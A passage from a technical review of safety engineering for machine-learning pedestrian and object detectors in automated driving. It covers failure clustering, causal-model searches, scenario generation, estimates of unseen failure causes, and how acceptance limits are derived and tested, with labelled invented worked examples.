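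To apply HUDD to missed pedestrians, the team would have to choose an output to trace back, such as the low "pedestrian" score where the person stood. The networks in the study always give an answer that the method can trace, such as a gaze direction, but a detector that misses someone draws no box for that person.

HUDD also needs access to the inside of the network, which a car maker may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a method that doesn't need this access. SAFE feeds each image on which the network failed into a different network that other researchers had trained on a large general collection of photographs. This second network turns the image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features, and a standard compression step reduces them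 to 256.

SAFE then groups the images with DBSCAN, which finds crowded regions. Its two settings are a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with enough neighbours within that distance becomes a core point, and core points within reach of each other belong to the same group. Isolated images usually count as noise. The groups can have any shape, and users don't have to choose the number of groups beforehand. For the head-position network, with a minimum of nine images, SAFE formed 20 groups from 1,580 failures.

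To compare the methods, Attaoui and colleagues listed simulator settings at which errors seemed likely, such as a head turned fully to one side. For the gaze network, SAFE's groups covered 92% of these settings and HUDD's covered 71%. SAFE's groups also covered more of the settings for the other two networks compared, with 64% against 50% and 80% against 60%. But the researchers based the list on what they already expected to cause errors, so the comparison is little evidence of which method is better at finding surprises like the teeth.

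Nineteen doctoral students were asked to choose, from a list of options, what the images in a group had in common. They answered correctly 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten, and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that more images help. A larger sample is more likely to include an image that does not belong, and a student looking for something common to all the images may then settle on the wrong feature.

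### Comparing failures with successes

HUDD and SAFE both analyze only failures, so a feature that is common throughout the data can look like a cause. For example, if 80 of the 90 pedestrians in a group of failures wear dark coats, the coats may seem to be the cause. Checking the successes too could show that 85% of all pedestrians filmed that winter wore dark coats.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes the third Luxembourg method, SEDE, which deals with this by generating both kinds of image. For each group of failures on real images, SEDE searches a simulator's settings for many varied images on which the network fails and many on which it succeeds. It then derives an expression that separates the two. For the pedestrian detector, the expression might be "sun less than 12° above the horizon, and less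 than 20° from the direction of the camera". This is more useful than "backlit" because an engineer can turn it directly into new tests or an order for images. However, the expression can only include things that the simulator has a setting for, so it will not include smears on the windshield if nobody modelled them.

Slice discovery serves a similar purpose without a simulator. It describes every test image by its features, including the images the network handled correctly, and looks for groups, or slices, with an error rate well above average. Some methods search combinations of recorded attributes, such as "night, rain, person with umbrella", so each slice already has a description. Others group images by visual features, and a person or a model that links images with text must then describe each group.

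Searching many slices will turn up some that look bad only by chance. Suppose a network misses 2% of people everywhere, and the software examines 1,000 separate slices of 50 people each. About three slices will contain five or more misses, an error rate of at least 10%. The team should therefore confirm a suspicious slice on new images before looking for its cause.

### What retraining on the groups gained

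The Luxembourg researchers also used the groups to choose new training images. HUDD selects the images closest to each group of failures from a large unlabelled pool, and people label only these. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups have the same weight, and retrains the network on the old and new images together. For the gaze network, it selected 1,615 images from a pool of 72,500.

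Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that used the same amount of labelling but chose images at random from the pool. One retrained the network on all of these images, and the other only on those it got wrong. The table gives the accuracy of each network before and after retraining, averaged over ten runs.

| Task of the network | Before | HUDD | Better of the two simpler methods |
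| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Points on the face | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

HUDD improved accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but its lead over the better alternative was only 0.30 to 2.08 points. For locating points on the face, random images alone produced 28.84 of the 30.24 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more images, and only a little from knowing which failures belonged together. HUDD's lead may also be overstated, because it chose images that resembled failures in the same test set used to measure accuracy. Attaoui and colleagues report improvements of up to 35% for SAFE and better overall results than HUDD.

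The groups seem more valuable for finding causes that new images would not fix. Retraining cannot make the gaze network report "straight ahead" if it has no output for that answer. Attaoui and colleagues advise engineers to first check the groups for such problems, then retrain, and change the network's architecture only if accuracy is still too low. A later description of the tool, *HUDD* (2022), adds that borderline cases can point to a different remedy, such as a second camera at another angle.

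### Searching recorded data for missing conditions

In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with the car supplier Bosch, Adee (2023) starts from what experts already believe and looks for recordings that do not fit, whereas clustering starts from a set of errors. Adee tested this approach on a car with four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detects other cars.

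First, experts drew a causal network. They assumed that the system misses a car more often if something hides it, the road causes reflections, or the car is partly outside the field of view. Adee then filled in the probabilities from 80% of the recordings and used the other 20% to look for surprises.

For each car in the second set, the causal network gives the probability of the observed outcome. This probability is low if, for example, the system missed a fully visible car on a dry road. Adee calculates a p-value, which is the share of cars in the first set whose outcome was at least as unlikely. A car with a p-value below 5% counts as a surprise. About 5% of cars should be surprises by chance, so the method flags any scene with a higher share. For example, two surprises are enough to flag a scene with 30 cars.

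Experts looked at the flagged scenes and either attributed them to chance or suggested a condition that the network lacked. For missed cars, they attributed 29 scenes to chance and found a possible explanation for more than 30 others. They named heavy traffic 20 times, vehicle size 20 times and cars loaded on a trailer 5 times. They also found label errors in 8 cases, which is a good reason to check labels early.

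Adee then added some of the suggested conditions to the causal network, one at a time, and repeated the search. If a condition matters, adding it should make fewer scenes surprising.

| Condition added as a cause of missed cars | Change in number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Type of road (highway or urban) | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
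| Whether the other car was parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for road type was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 entries from highways and only 863 from urban roads. Traffic density also explained when cars were hidden, and adding it as a factor in occlusion reduced the number of flagged scenes by almost half. Traffic density therefore influences both occlusion and misses, so Adee had to recalculate the effect of occlusion. For largely hidden cars in one area roughly 50 to 70 m from the vehicle, the estimated probability of a miss rose from 0.79 to 0.95. A team with a limit of 0.8 for that area would have wrongly accepted the original estimate.

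A drop in flagged scenes shows that the new model fits the recordings better, which is weaker evidence than changing the traffic and observing the result. The method also depends on labels. Vehicle size came up as often as traffic density, but Adee tested only conditions already labelled in the data. The method also cannot identify conditions that never occurred during the recordings.

### Generating the failures instead of waiting for them

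Two years later, Wan (2025), in a master's thesis with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, still found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. The thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, proposes a tool that generates these conditions from a formal vocabulary of driving scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres.

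Language models can generate scenarios with less preparation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a prototype that runs on a single laptop. One model receives a description of the system, its surroundings and its requirements, and writes four scenarios at a time. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. The prototype uses two different models because a single model tended to confirm its own work. A simulator then runs each scenario, and ordinary software selects the next step. If the system failed often enough, the first model writes variations on the scenario. Otherwise, it receives a list of recent scenarios and must write something different.

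Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a round room without hitting obstacles. They generated 512 scenarios with the language models and 512 with each of two random generators, and ran every scenario 50 times. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language models' scenarios.

The comparison somewhat favors the language models, which usually placed ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random generators varied both numbers. A random generator that always used the maximum would also have produced harder rooms, but the study did not include one. The language models also covered fewer kinds of layout, sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, and occasionally turned a difficult scenario into an easy one when they were supposed to write a variation. Hodge and colleagues recommend using language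 models in addition to random generation.

The variations are probably the most interesting part for an investigation. A team with one unexplained failure could ask for fifty similar scenes and see which ones the component also fails on. So far, the prototype handles only static obstacles, not moving ones such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb.

### Waymo and the freeway closures

After a failure on public roads, a company may have to act before it knows the cause. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said this caused no collisions or injuries. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and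 kept its cars running on city streets.

These events could have several causes. The cars may not have detected the cones, or they may have detected them but not inferred that the whole road was closed. The planning software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake. Perhaps nobody had written a requirement for closures that police enforce with moving cars. An investigator with the logs would first check whether the car's internal representation of the road included the closure, because if it did, retraining the detector would not help.

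Pausing freeway driving is a sensible first measure because it works whichever of these is true, but it does not repair anything. The same applies to a recall without a remedy. Carscoops (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

Waymo's overall record would not have revealed the problem. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. So few of those miles involve freeway closures that cars could repeatedly fail in them without changing the average much.

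### Where investigations go wrong

A rise in accuracy after the team adds the failed images to the training set does not show that missing images caused the failures, though it is tempting to stop investigating there. Accuracy rose in most of the Luxembourg experiments even when the researchers added random images. To check the cause, the team needs to compare the retrained network's miss rate for the group in question with that of a network retrained on the same number of other images.

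People may also accept a plausible explanation without testing it. Hodge and colleagues read the descriptions of their worst scenarios and concluded that dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point were a triggering condition. Two of the three worst scenarios fit this description, and one of them is a revision of the other, described as having fewer obstacles near the start. In 50 runs, collisions fell from 144 to 89 with the revision, as expected, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2. If the cluster were the whole explanation, thinning it out should not have made the robot run out of time more often. The two rooms may differ in other ways, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it is a reason to test a pair of rooms that differ only in the cluster.

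Sometimes a group mixes two causes. The 90 "low sun" cases might include 30 caused by a dirty windshield, which scatters light most noticeably when the sun is low. The images look alike, so an engineer or a clustering algorithm may not separate them, but the one-factor test can. If raising the sun prevents the failure in two thirds of the scenes and cleaning the windshield prevents it in the rest, the team should split the group and choose a measure for each part. HUDD allows for groups without a clear common cause by limiting how many new training images are selected for each group.

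The last 40 cases resemble no others. DBSCAN sets them aside as noise, but some could come from a rare condition in which the network always fails. Suppose a condition occurs in one encounter in 10,000, and the network misses the person every time. The 40,000 recorded encounters would contain about four such failures. With a minimum of nine images per group, SAFE could not form a group from them, and the team would need around 90,000 encounters to expect nine. SAFE's retraining step also skips new images that are unlike any known group.

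When a failure fits no group, the team can search its unlabelled recordings for similar scenes, or build variations in the simulator to see whether the failure recurs. If neither explains it, the failure should stay on the list as unexplained, with a note on how badly it could have ended, so that someone can compare it with the next failure that fits no group.

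## How each analysis corrects the other and shapes the safety measures

Once a team finds the cause of an unexplained failure, it can add a row to the FMEA table, which leads to new tests. This exchange is worthwhile only if forward analysis and failure investigation find different things. Some evidence that they do comes from a London service for patients taking warfarin, an anti-clotting drug. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two groups of five staff look for risks in the service. One group used a hospital version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with "what if" questions, and found 61. Each group found fewer than half of the other's risks. Neither list overlapped much with the causes found in earlier incident investigations there.

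The FMEA group had six hours and the SWIFT group two, and the researchers compared the lists with the incident investigations only informally. The study therefore can't show how much each method adds, but it suggests that one analysis by one group leaves a lot out.

### What passes in each direction

| From | To | What the team passes on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMEA table | Validation | Test conditions, metrics and labels for failures | Test people who are a quarter visible, count the images before the first box, and label any miss "occlusion" |
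| Failure investigation | FMEA table | New rows and refuted causes | Add "people behind umbrellas" and mark "rain" as refuted |
| Validation | FMEA table and fault tree | Measured frequencies and diagnostic coverage | Replace "the radar catches most of these" with 50% |
| Fault tree | Failure investigation | The order in which to work on findings | Take occlusion before low light, because the radar often misses hidden people too |

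*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through BSI's example of a network that recognises traffic signs. The example names six features that could disturb the network, including rain, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. One requirement is that the images cover every viable combination, up to 1,728 in all. When the developers checked their images against the list, they found too few with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

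The labels need a "none of these" option. Without it, an annotator who sees an odd failure will probably pick the nearest label, and the table will look complete because nobody could report a gap.

In the other direction, recording a refuted cause can save as much work as adding a new row, because without a note the next engineer may propose the same cause and order the same images again. New rows can come from simulation as well as from the road. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development and testing, publishes OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing traffic scenes. ASAM's *B.8 Workflows for safety engineers* includes using the format to derive new insufficiencies and triggering conditions from a simulation run, and to replay variants of a critical scene from the road.

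A team can also add rows too quickly. Adee's search for surprising recordings, which *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) also describes, assumes that any scene with too many surprises has a missing triggering condition. Wrong labels or a poorly estimated probability could also cause the surprises, so a condition added this way should count as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

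### Choosing where to reduce an error

For a single error class, the rate of uncaught errors is *e*(1 − *c*), with *e* the network's error rate and *c* the diagnostic coverage. If every error belongs to one class, the team can add up the classes and compare the sum with the limit:

*e*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *c*₂) + … ≤ limit

Burton sets a target for the network and a required diagnostic coverage for each class. Raising coverage from 50% to 90% cuts the remaining errors to a fifth. To get the same result from training alone, the network would have to make 80% fewer errors of that class.

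The timing of the errors also affects the choice of safety measure. Burton notes that post-processing may filter out sporadic errors even if they are frequent, while consecutive errors may be harder to detect. If the box around a person disappears in one image in ten, a tracker is enough to fill the gap using the person's earlier position. But if the network never draws a box around someone crouching, the tracker has no earlier position to use, so the team needs better training or another sensor.

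Tests can also show where an operation-time measure is needed. In Hawkins's example, the chosen network met its required score in artificial haze up to a strength of 0.5. The developers report such limits to the designers of the rest of the vehicle, who could then make the car slow down in thicker fog.

Burton's trade-off between error classes, in which good filtering of false detections lets training favour fewer misses, becomes a practical question when a team picks a network. Hawkins describes training many candidates, keeping those that meet the requirements, and choosing a "Pareto optimal" one. A candidate is Pareto optimal if no other does better on one kind of error without doing worse on another. Several candidates can satisfy this, as in the following invented example:

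| Network | Misses per 20,000 encounters | False boxes per 100 hours | False boxes left by a filter that removes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| C | 44 | 120 | 12 |

Suppose the car may brake for a false box at most five times in 100 hours. No candidate meets this limit without the filter. With the filter, A and B qualify, and the team should take B because it misses a third fewer people than A. A filter that removed 96% of false boxes would leave C with 4.8, so the team could choose C, but it would first have to measure the filter on C's own false boxes, because they may last longer than A's and be harder to remove.

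A single overall score can hide this choice. Hawkins's example combines missed signs, false signs and misplaced boxes into one number, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Two networks can both score 0.92 even if one misses more signs and the other reports more false ones. Hawkins acknowledges that developers need to understand how each kind of error affects the score. For a car with a good filter against false boxes, setting a separate limit for each kind of error seems safer.

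### One cycle with invented numbers

Suppose the team chooses network B and tests it on 20,000 independent encounters with pedestrians. In 60 of them, the network misses the pedestrian for long enough to matter. At most 0.05% of encounters, or 10 in 20,000, may include a miss that nothing else in the car catches. The team has measured the radar's diagnostic coverage in separate staged tests.

| Error class | Misses | Radar coverage | Expected misses remaining |
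| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low light | 24 | 90% | 2.4 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Image disturbance, such as spray or sensor noise | 12 | 80% | 2.4 |
| In no row of the table | 9 | 0% | 9.0 |
| Total | 60 | | 21.3 |

The remaining rate is 21.3 in 20,000, or 0.1065%, which is more than twice the limit. The 0% in the fourth row is an assumption. The radar may have detected some of these nine people, but until the team knows what the cases have in common, it has no basis for claiming that the radar will detect the next one.

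Low light causes the most misses, but even if the network never missed a person in low light, the miss rate would still be 0.0945%. The unexplained cases and occlusion account for 16.5 of the 21.3 remaining misses, so the team starts with those.

The recordings of the nine cases show people behind open umbrellas in the rain. Either could be the cause, so the team films people with umbrellas on a dry day and people without umbrellas in the rain. The network misses many of the people with umbrellas but hardly any of the others, which suggests that the umbrella is the cause. The team adds a row to the table and umbrella images to the training data.

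For occlusion, the team chooses an operation-time measure: the car drives more slowly beside parked cars, so it has more time to react when a person comes into view. In staged tests, the radar and the lower speed together handle 90% of the network's misses. With the old coverage of 50%, the network would have had to cut its misses from 15 to 3 to leave as few unhandled.

The team retrains the network and tests it on a fresh sample of 20,000 encounters:

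| Error class | Misses | Coverage | Expected misses remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low light | 24 | 90% | 2.4 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Image disturbance | 12 | 80% | 2.4 |
| People behind umbrellas | 2 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Total | 53 | | 8.3 |

With slower driving and the new images together, the estimate is now 0.0415%, which is below the limit. Slower driving alone would have left it at 0.0765%, and the new images alone at 0.0715%, both above the limit. But the estimate is based on so few misses that its upper confidence bound would still exceed the limit.

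The drop from nine umbrella misses to two could also be partly luck. If retraining had changed nothing, each of the eleven misses would have been equally likely to fall in either sample, and the second sample would have contained two or fewer about 3% of the time. Even this figure overstates the evidence that retraining helped, since the team noticed umbrellas because the first sample contained so many such misses. Running the old and new networks on the same staged umbrella scenes would be a better test. The three unchanged counts are also a simplification, since a count of 24 typically varies by about five from sample to sample, so a small deterioration in low light could go unnoticed.

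These rates apply to the road only if the 20,000 encounters have the same mix of conditions as the operational design domain. Burton wants test inputs that are both representative and able to reveal failures, but a representative sample contains few difficult cases. With importance sampling, testers can meet both aims by including more of the difficult encounters and giving each one less weight in the result. If low sun occurs in 0.1% of encounters on the road but 10% of the tests, each miss in low sun counts as a hundredth of a miss. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses this method to estimate a self-driving car's crash rate, in a test that should also uncover failure modes outside the predefined scenarios.

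### Estimating what the table still lacks

In the first sample, 9 of 60 failures (15%) had no matching row in the table. In the second, all 53 failures had a row in the enlarged table. That is encouraging, but even if 5% of failures still had no row, a sample of 53 would contain none of them about 7% of the time.

The share of failures without a row also doesn't show how many rows are missing. The nine failures had one cause, so one new row covered them all. Nine failures with nine different causes would be a much worse sign, because causes that appear only once suggest that many others have not appeared yet.

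The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, interprets this as leaving out one observation at a time. If one failure is removed from the list, its cause will be missing from the rest only if that failure was the sole example of it. If nine of 60 failures each had a cause seen only once, the estimated chance that the next failure has a new cause would be 9/60, or 15%.

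None of the team's four broad classes occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic. "Low light" could include dark coats at dusk, headlight glare and unlit crossings, each with its own cause. Suppose the team sorts the same 60 failures into twelve finer causes, of which six occur once, two occur twice, and the other four occur 9, 11, 14 and 16 times. The estimate is then 6/60, or 10%.

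The same counts give two other estimates:

- The Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new causes another sample of the same size will reveal. It takes the number of causes seen an odd number of times and subtracts the number seen an even number of times, which gives 8 − 4 = 4.
- A Chao estimate gives a lower bound for the number of unseen causes. It squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice, which gives 36/4 = 9.

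According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the Good–Toulmin estimate performs well up to a doubling of the data but can become unstable beyond that. For a new sample twice the size of the first, the single cause seen 16 times would have a weight of 65,536 in the sum. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as species discovery, notes that a Chao estimate is more than a lower bound only if unseen kinds and kinds seen once are about equally easy to detect.

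All these estimates assume independent observations from an unchanging mix, so 60 failures from one rainy week would make them misleading. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that even with perfect sampling, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate need not approach zero for some distributions, however much data there is.

The choice of categories matters at least as much. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimate how much of a system's future use will fall in conditions with too few examples in the data. When they divided activities in wearable-sensor motion data further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the number of states in one dataset rose from 14 to 78, and the share of use in states with too few examples rose too. With still finer divisions, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. They calculate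 these results from observed frequencies, so states that never occurred count as zero. Because the estimate depends so much on the categories, a team should fix them before looking at it. Otherwise the team could get almost any result it wants by changing the categories.

Capture–recapture needs two independent searches instead of one large sample. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by tagging some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have tags. If two teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards with *N*₁₂ in common, the estimated total is *N*₁*N*₂/*N*₁₂. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied this to two contractors competing to supply the same British military equipment for a land vehicle. Their final lists contained 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 47. Together the contractors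 had found 46, so the formula suggests they had missed only one.

That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and overlook the subtle ones, the overlap is large and the formula underestimates the total. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and used HAZOP and checklists, so they may well have missed the same hazards. The estimate also depends on how the lists are worded, because someone has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. Halfway through the project, a different auditor's comparison had given a total of about 68. For the warfarin clinic, the two groups found 103 risks. The results allow an overlap of at most 30, which would mean a total of about 146.

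A team's FMEA and its failure investigations should not be treated as the two searches if investigators label failures with the table's rows, because the searches would not be independent and their overlap would be too large. Two groups that fill in separate tables before seeing each other's work come closer to the independence the formula requires. Software engineers have used capture–recapture in a similar way to decide when to stop inspecting a program, but Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that few studies had compared the predictions with the number of defects that actually remained.

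### Completeness checks for driving scenarios

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem to decide when a team has recorded enough traffic scenarios. The problem is to work out how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a set, and here the pictures are types of scenario, such as a lane change. The researchers add one imaginary type that nobody has seen yet, choose its probability, and simulate how many recorded scenarios it takes to see every type at least once with 95% confidence. If the team has recorded more than that and found no new type, it can stop collecting.

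The method usually requires about 3,000 recordings for an imaginary type that makes up one scenario in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. One invented city catalogue requires about 46,000 even for the one-in-1,000 type, because some of its known types are very rare. Like Good–Turing, the method assumes independent samples. Hauer and colleagues add that the recordings must cover the whole driving task, not just one stretch of highway.

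In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) apply the method to public recordings of highway traffic, using a neural network to find the categories. They face the same trade-off as Pal and colleagues, since a catalogue with more categories describes traffic more precisely but takes more data to complete. Their software also assigns each scenario to the nearest category, so a new kind of scenario would get an existing label unless someone also checks how well it fits.

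Even a complete catalogue of traffic scenarios would leave the pedestrian table incomplete, because a scenario such as "pedestrian crosses from the right" covers people with and without umbrellas. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the operational design domain from whether the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. Recordings made only in summer miss relevant details of the domain. If the recordings show many umbrellas but nobody labelled them, the detail is missing only from the scenarios, which is easier to fix because the team already has the images.

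### What retraining invalidates

After retraining, the team has to measure the error rates of all classes again. The change in diagnostic coverage is easier to overlook. Coverage changes even if nobody touched the radar, because it is a share of the network's errors and retraining changes which errors the network makes.

Suppose the old network missed 100 people, 80 in the open and 20 beside vans. The radar detected 95% of those in the open and 20% of those beside vans, or 80 people in total, so its coverage was 80%. The new network misses only 20 people in the open but still misses 20 beside vans. The radar detects 19 of those in the open and 4 of those beside vans, so its coverage falls to 57.5%. The new network misses 60% fewer people, but the number missed by both the network and the radar falls only from 20 to 17. A team that kept using the old coverage figure would expect that number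 to fall to 8.

Some tests also lose their value when the system changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car changes lanes into a tight gap and comes too close to another car. A later version that keeps a greater distance doesn't change lanes at all, so the test no longer tests a lane change. They conclude that developers must generate new test cases for each version. The problem is smaller for a detector that processes fixed recordings, but once the car slows down beside parked cars, it meets pedestrians at different distances and angles, and old recordings no longer show what its camera would see.

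Other results remain valid after retraining. The hazards and the frequency of low sun on the road stay the same, and the rows remain useful as a list of things to test. The structure of the fault tree usually stays the same too, unless the team has added or removed a check. But a refuted cause needs to be re-examined if the evidence against it came from the old network.

### A record that links row, test, failure and measure

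To know which results are out of date, the team needs a record of where each one came from. For the umbrella row, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Row | No box around a person behind an open umbrella |
| Failures | Nine recordings from the first sample, network version 7 |
| Test of the cause | Dry scenes with umbrellas: many misses; rainy scenes without: hardly any |
| Refuted cause | Rain |
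| Measure | Umbrella images added to the training data for version 8 |
| Result | Two misses in the second sample, version 8 |
| Diagnostic coverage | Not measured; assumed to be 0% |

The last entry shows where a test could lower the estimate without any change to the car. Testing the radar with umbrellas might reveal that it detects most of these people.

Hawkins reports that ISO's specification 8800 requires developers to be able to trace each refined safety requirement to a higher-level requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to the causes and triggering conditions of an insufficiency. Hawkins also recommends a development log that records the reasons for each decision, and has people from outside the development team create the final test data. An assessor can check such a record by picking a failure and asking what changed because of it, or by picking a measure and asking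 which failure or row it addresses.

### When to stop

The team can stop work on a single row when further improvement would hardly change the total, which is why it left low light alone. Stopping the whole cycle requires more evidence. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ISO 21448 calls for proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe scenarios is sufficiently low. For the pedestrian detector, the team could require that the remaining rate is below the limit by a margin that allows for chance, that no serious failure is unexplained, and that few failures in a fresh sample need a new row.

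The team should write these conditions down before the first cycle. A team that keeps repeating the test until one sample falls below the limit will eventually pass by luck, even if the network never improves.

Sometimes the cycle can't reach the limit at reasonable cost. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that triggering events may have a heavy tail, meaning that many rare events together make up a large share of the risk. Discovering enough of them may then be too expensive, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown conditions, each occurring in one encounter in a million, and the car always fails in them. Together they cause failures in 0.1% of encounters, twice the limit. A sample of 20,000 encounters reveals about 20 of these failures, nearly all with different causes. Fixing every cause found would prevent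 about 2% of such failures. The team would need almost 700,000 encounters, or about 35 such samples, to find half of the conditions.

The Good–Turing estimate would give an early warning, because almost every cause would appear only once. Instead of adding rows one at a time, the team would then need a measure that works even when the cause is unknown, such as a lower speed, a different kind of sensor or a smaller operational design domain.

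## Testing whether the acceptance criteria are met

At the end of its second cycle, the team in the worked example estimated that in 0.0415% of encounters, nothing in the car would catch the network's miss. The team's limit was 0.05%. It has to justify that limit and show that the true rate, not just the estimate, is below it before it can rely on this result.

### From a limit for the car to a target for the component

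Developers often set the limit for a whole car by comparing it with a risk that people already accept. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an example from ISO 21448, step by step, for an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system may do this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between two collisions, and then applies a safety factor. The comparison is too strict because some unwanted braking causes no collision, but it is also too lenient because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause.

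BSI's traffic-sign example extends to the component level. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of stop signs the car passes in that distance. The result is the permissible probability of missing a single sign. For instance, if a car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one every 100,000 miles, the permissible probability is 1 in 20,000.

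The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system's designers work out how many of those frames the network must detect it in. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine how far away the detections must begin. The network must therefore detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames with a sign within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to less than 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres. The single score of 0.90 that the network must reach is based on these three requirements.

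The 95% target also needs a limit on consecutive misses. At 50 km/h and 20 images per second, the car records about 115 frames while it covers the 80 metres. A network that misses a random 5% of each sign's frames will practically never miss a whole sign. Another network could also reach 95% by missing every frame of one sign in 20 and no frames of the others, but the car would then drive through 5% of stop signs. Whether the limit on false signs is acceptable depends on later processing, because 1% of frames at this rate could mean a false stop sign every five seconds.

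When several components contribute to a hazard, a fault tree can divide the permissible risk among them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, using a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. They first apply HAZOP to the data passed between the robot's parts. For the data that object detection sends to path planning, they use the guide word "wrong value" to identify misclassification as a cause and a collision with the equipment as a possible consequence. They then write down the chain of events between each cause and its consequences, since a HAZOP table does not convert directly into a fault tree. Finally, they join the chains with logic gates to form a tree with a top event such as "the robot comes too close to the equipment".

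Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from those of the basic events, or start from a tolerable top-event probability and derive limits for the basic events. Suppose it is tolerable for the robot to come too close in one mission in 10,000, and other causes account for 40% of that limit. Misclassification can then be allowed to cause the event in 6 missions in 100,000. If a separate acoustic system catches 98% of dangerous misclassifications, the network can be allowed to make a dangerous misclassification in 0.3% of missions. Dong and colleagues recommend trying several such divisions to find one that the components can achieve.

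They suggest taking the tolerable probability from the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that historical data may be lacking. Without such data, the tolerable probability would be a guess, however precisely the 0.3% was calculated from it.

### Burton's formulas

Burton expresses the step from test results to the acceptance criterion in a series of formulas. The first is the contract from the forward analysis. Whenever an input *i* satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output of the learned system *M* must satisfy the guarantee *G*:

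for every *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Nobody can check this for every possible image. Burton therefore asks how probable it is that the system meets the guarantee. If P(*i*) is the probability that input *i* occurs in the operational design domain, the condition is:

(sum of P(*i*) where *A* and *G* hold) / (sum of P(*i*) where *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

*AC*, the acceptance criterion, is here the lowest tolerable probability of meeting the guarantee, so the team's limit of 0.05% corresponds to an *AC* of 99.95%.

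For a car in traffic, no one knows P(*i*) exactly, so the measured failure rate λ has to stand in for it:

λ = (tested inputs where *A* holds but *G* does not) / (tested inputs where *A* holds)

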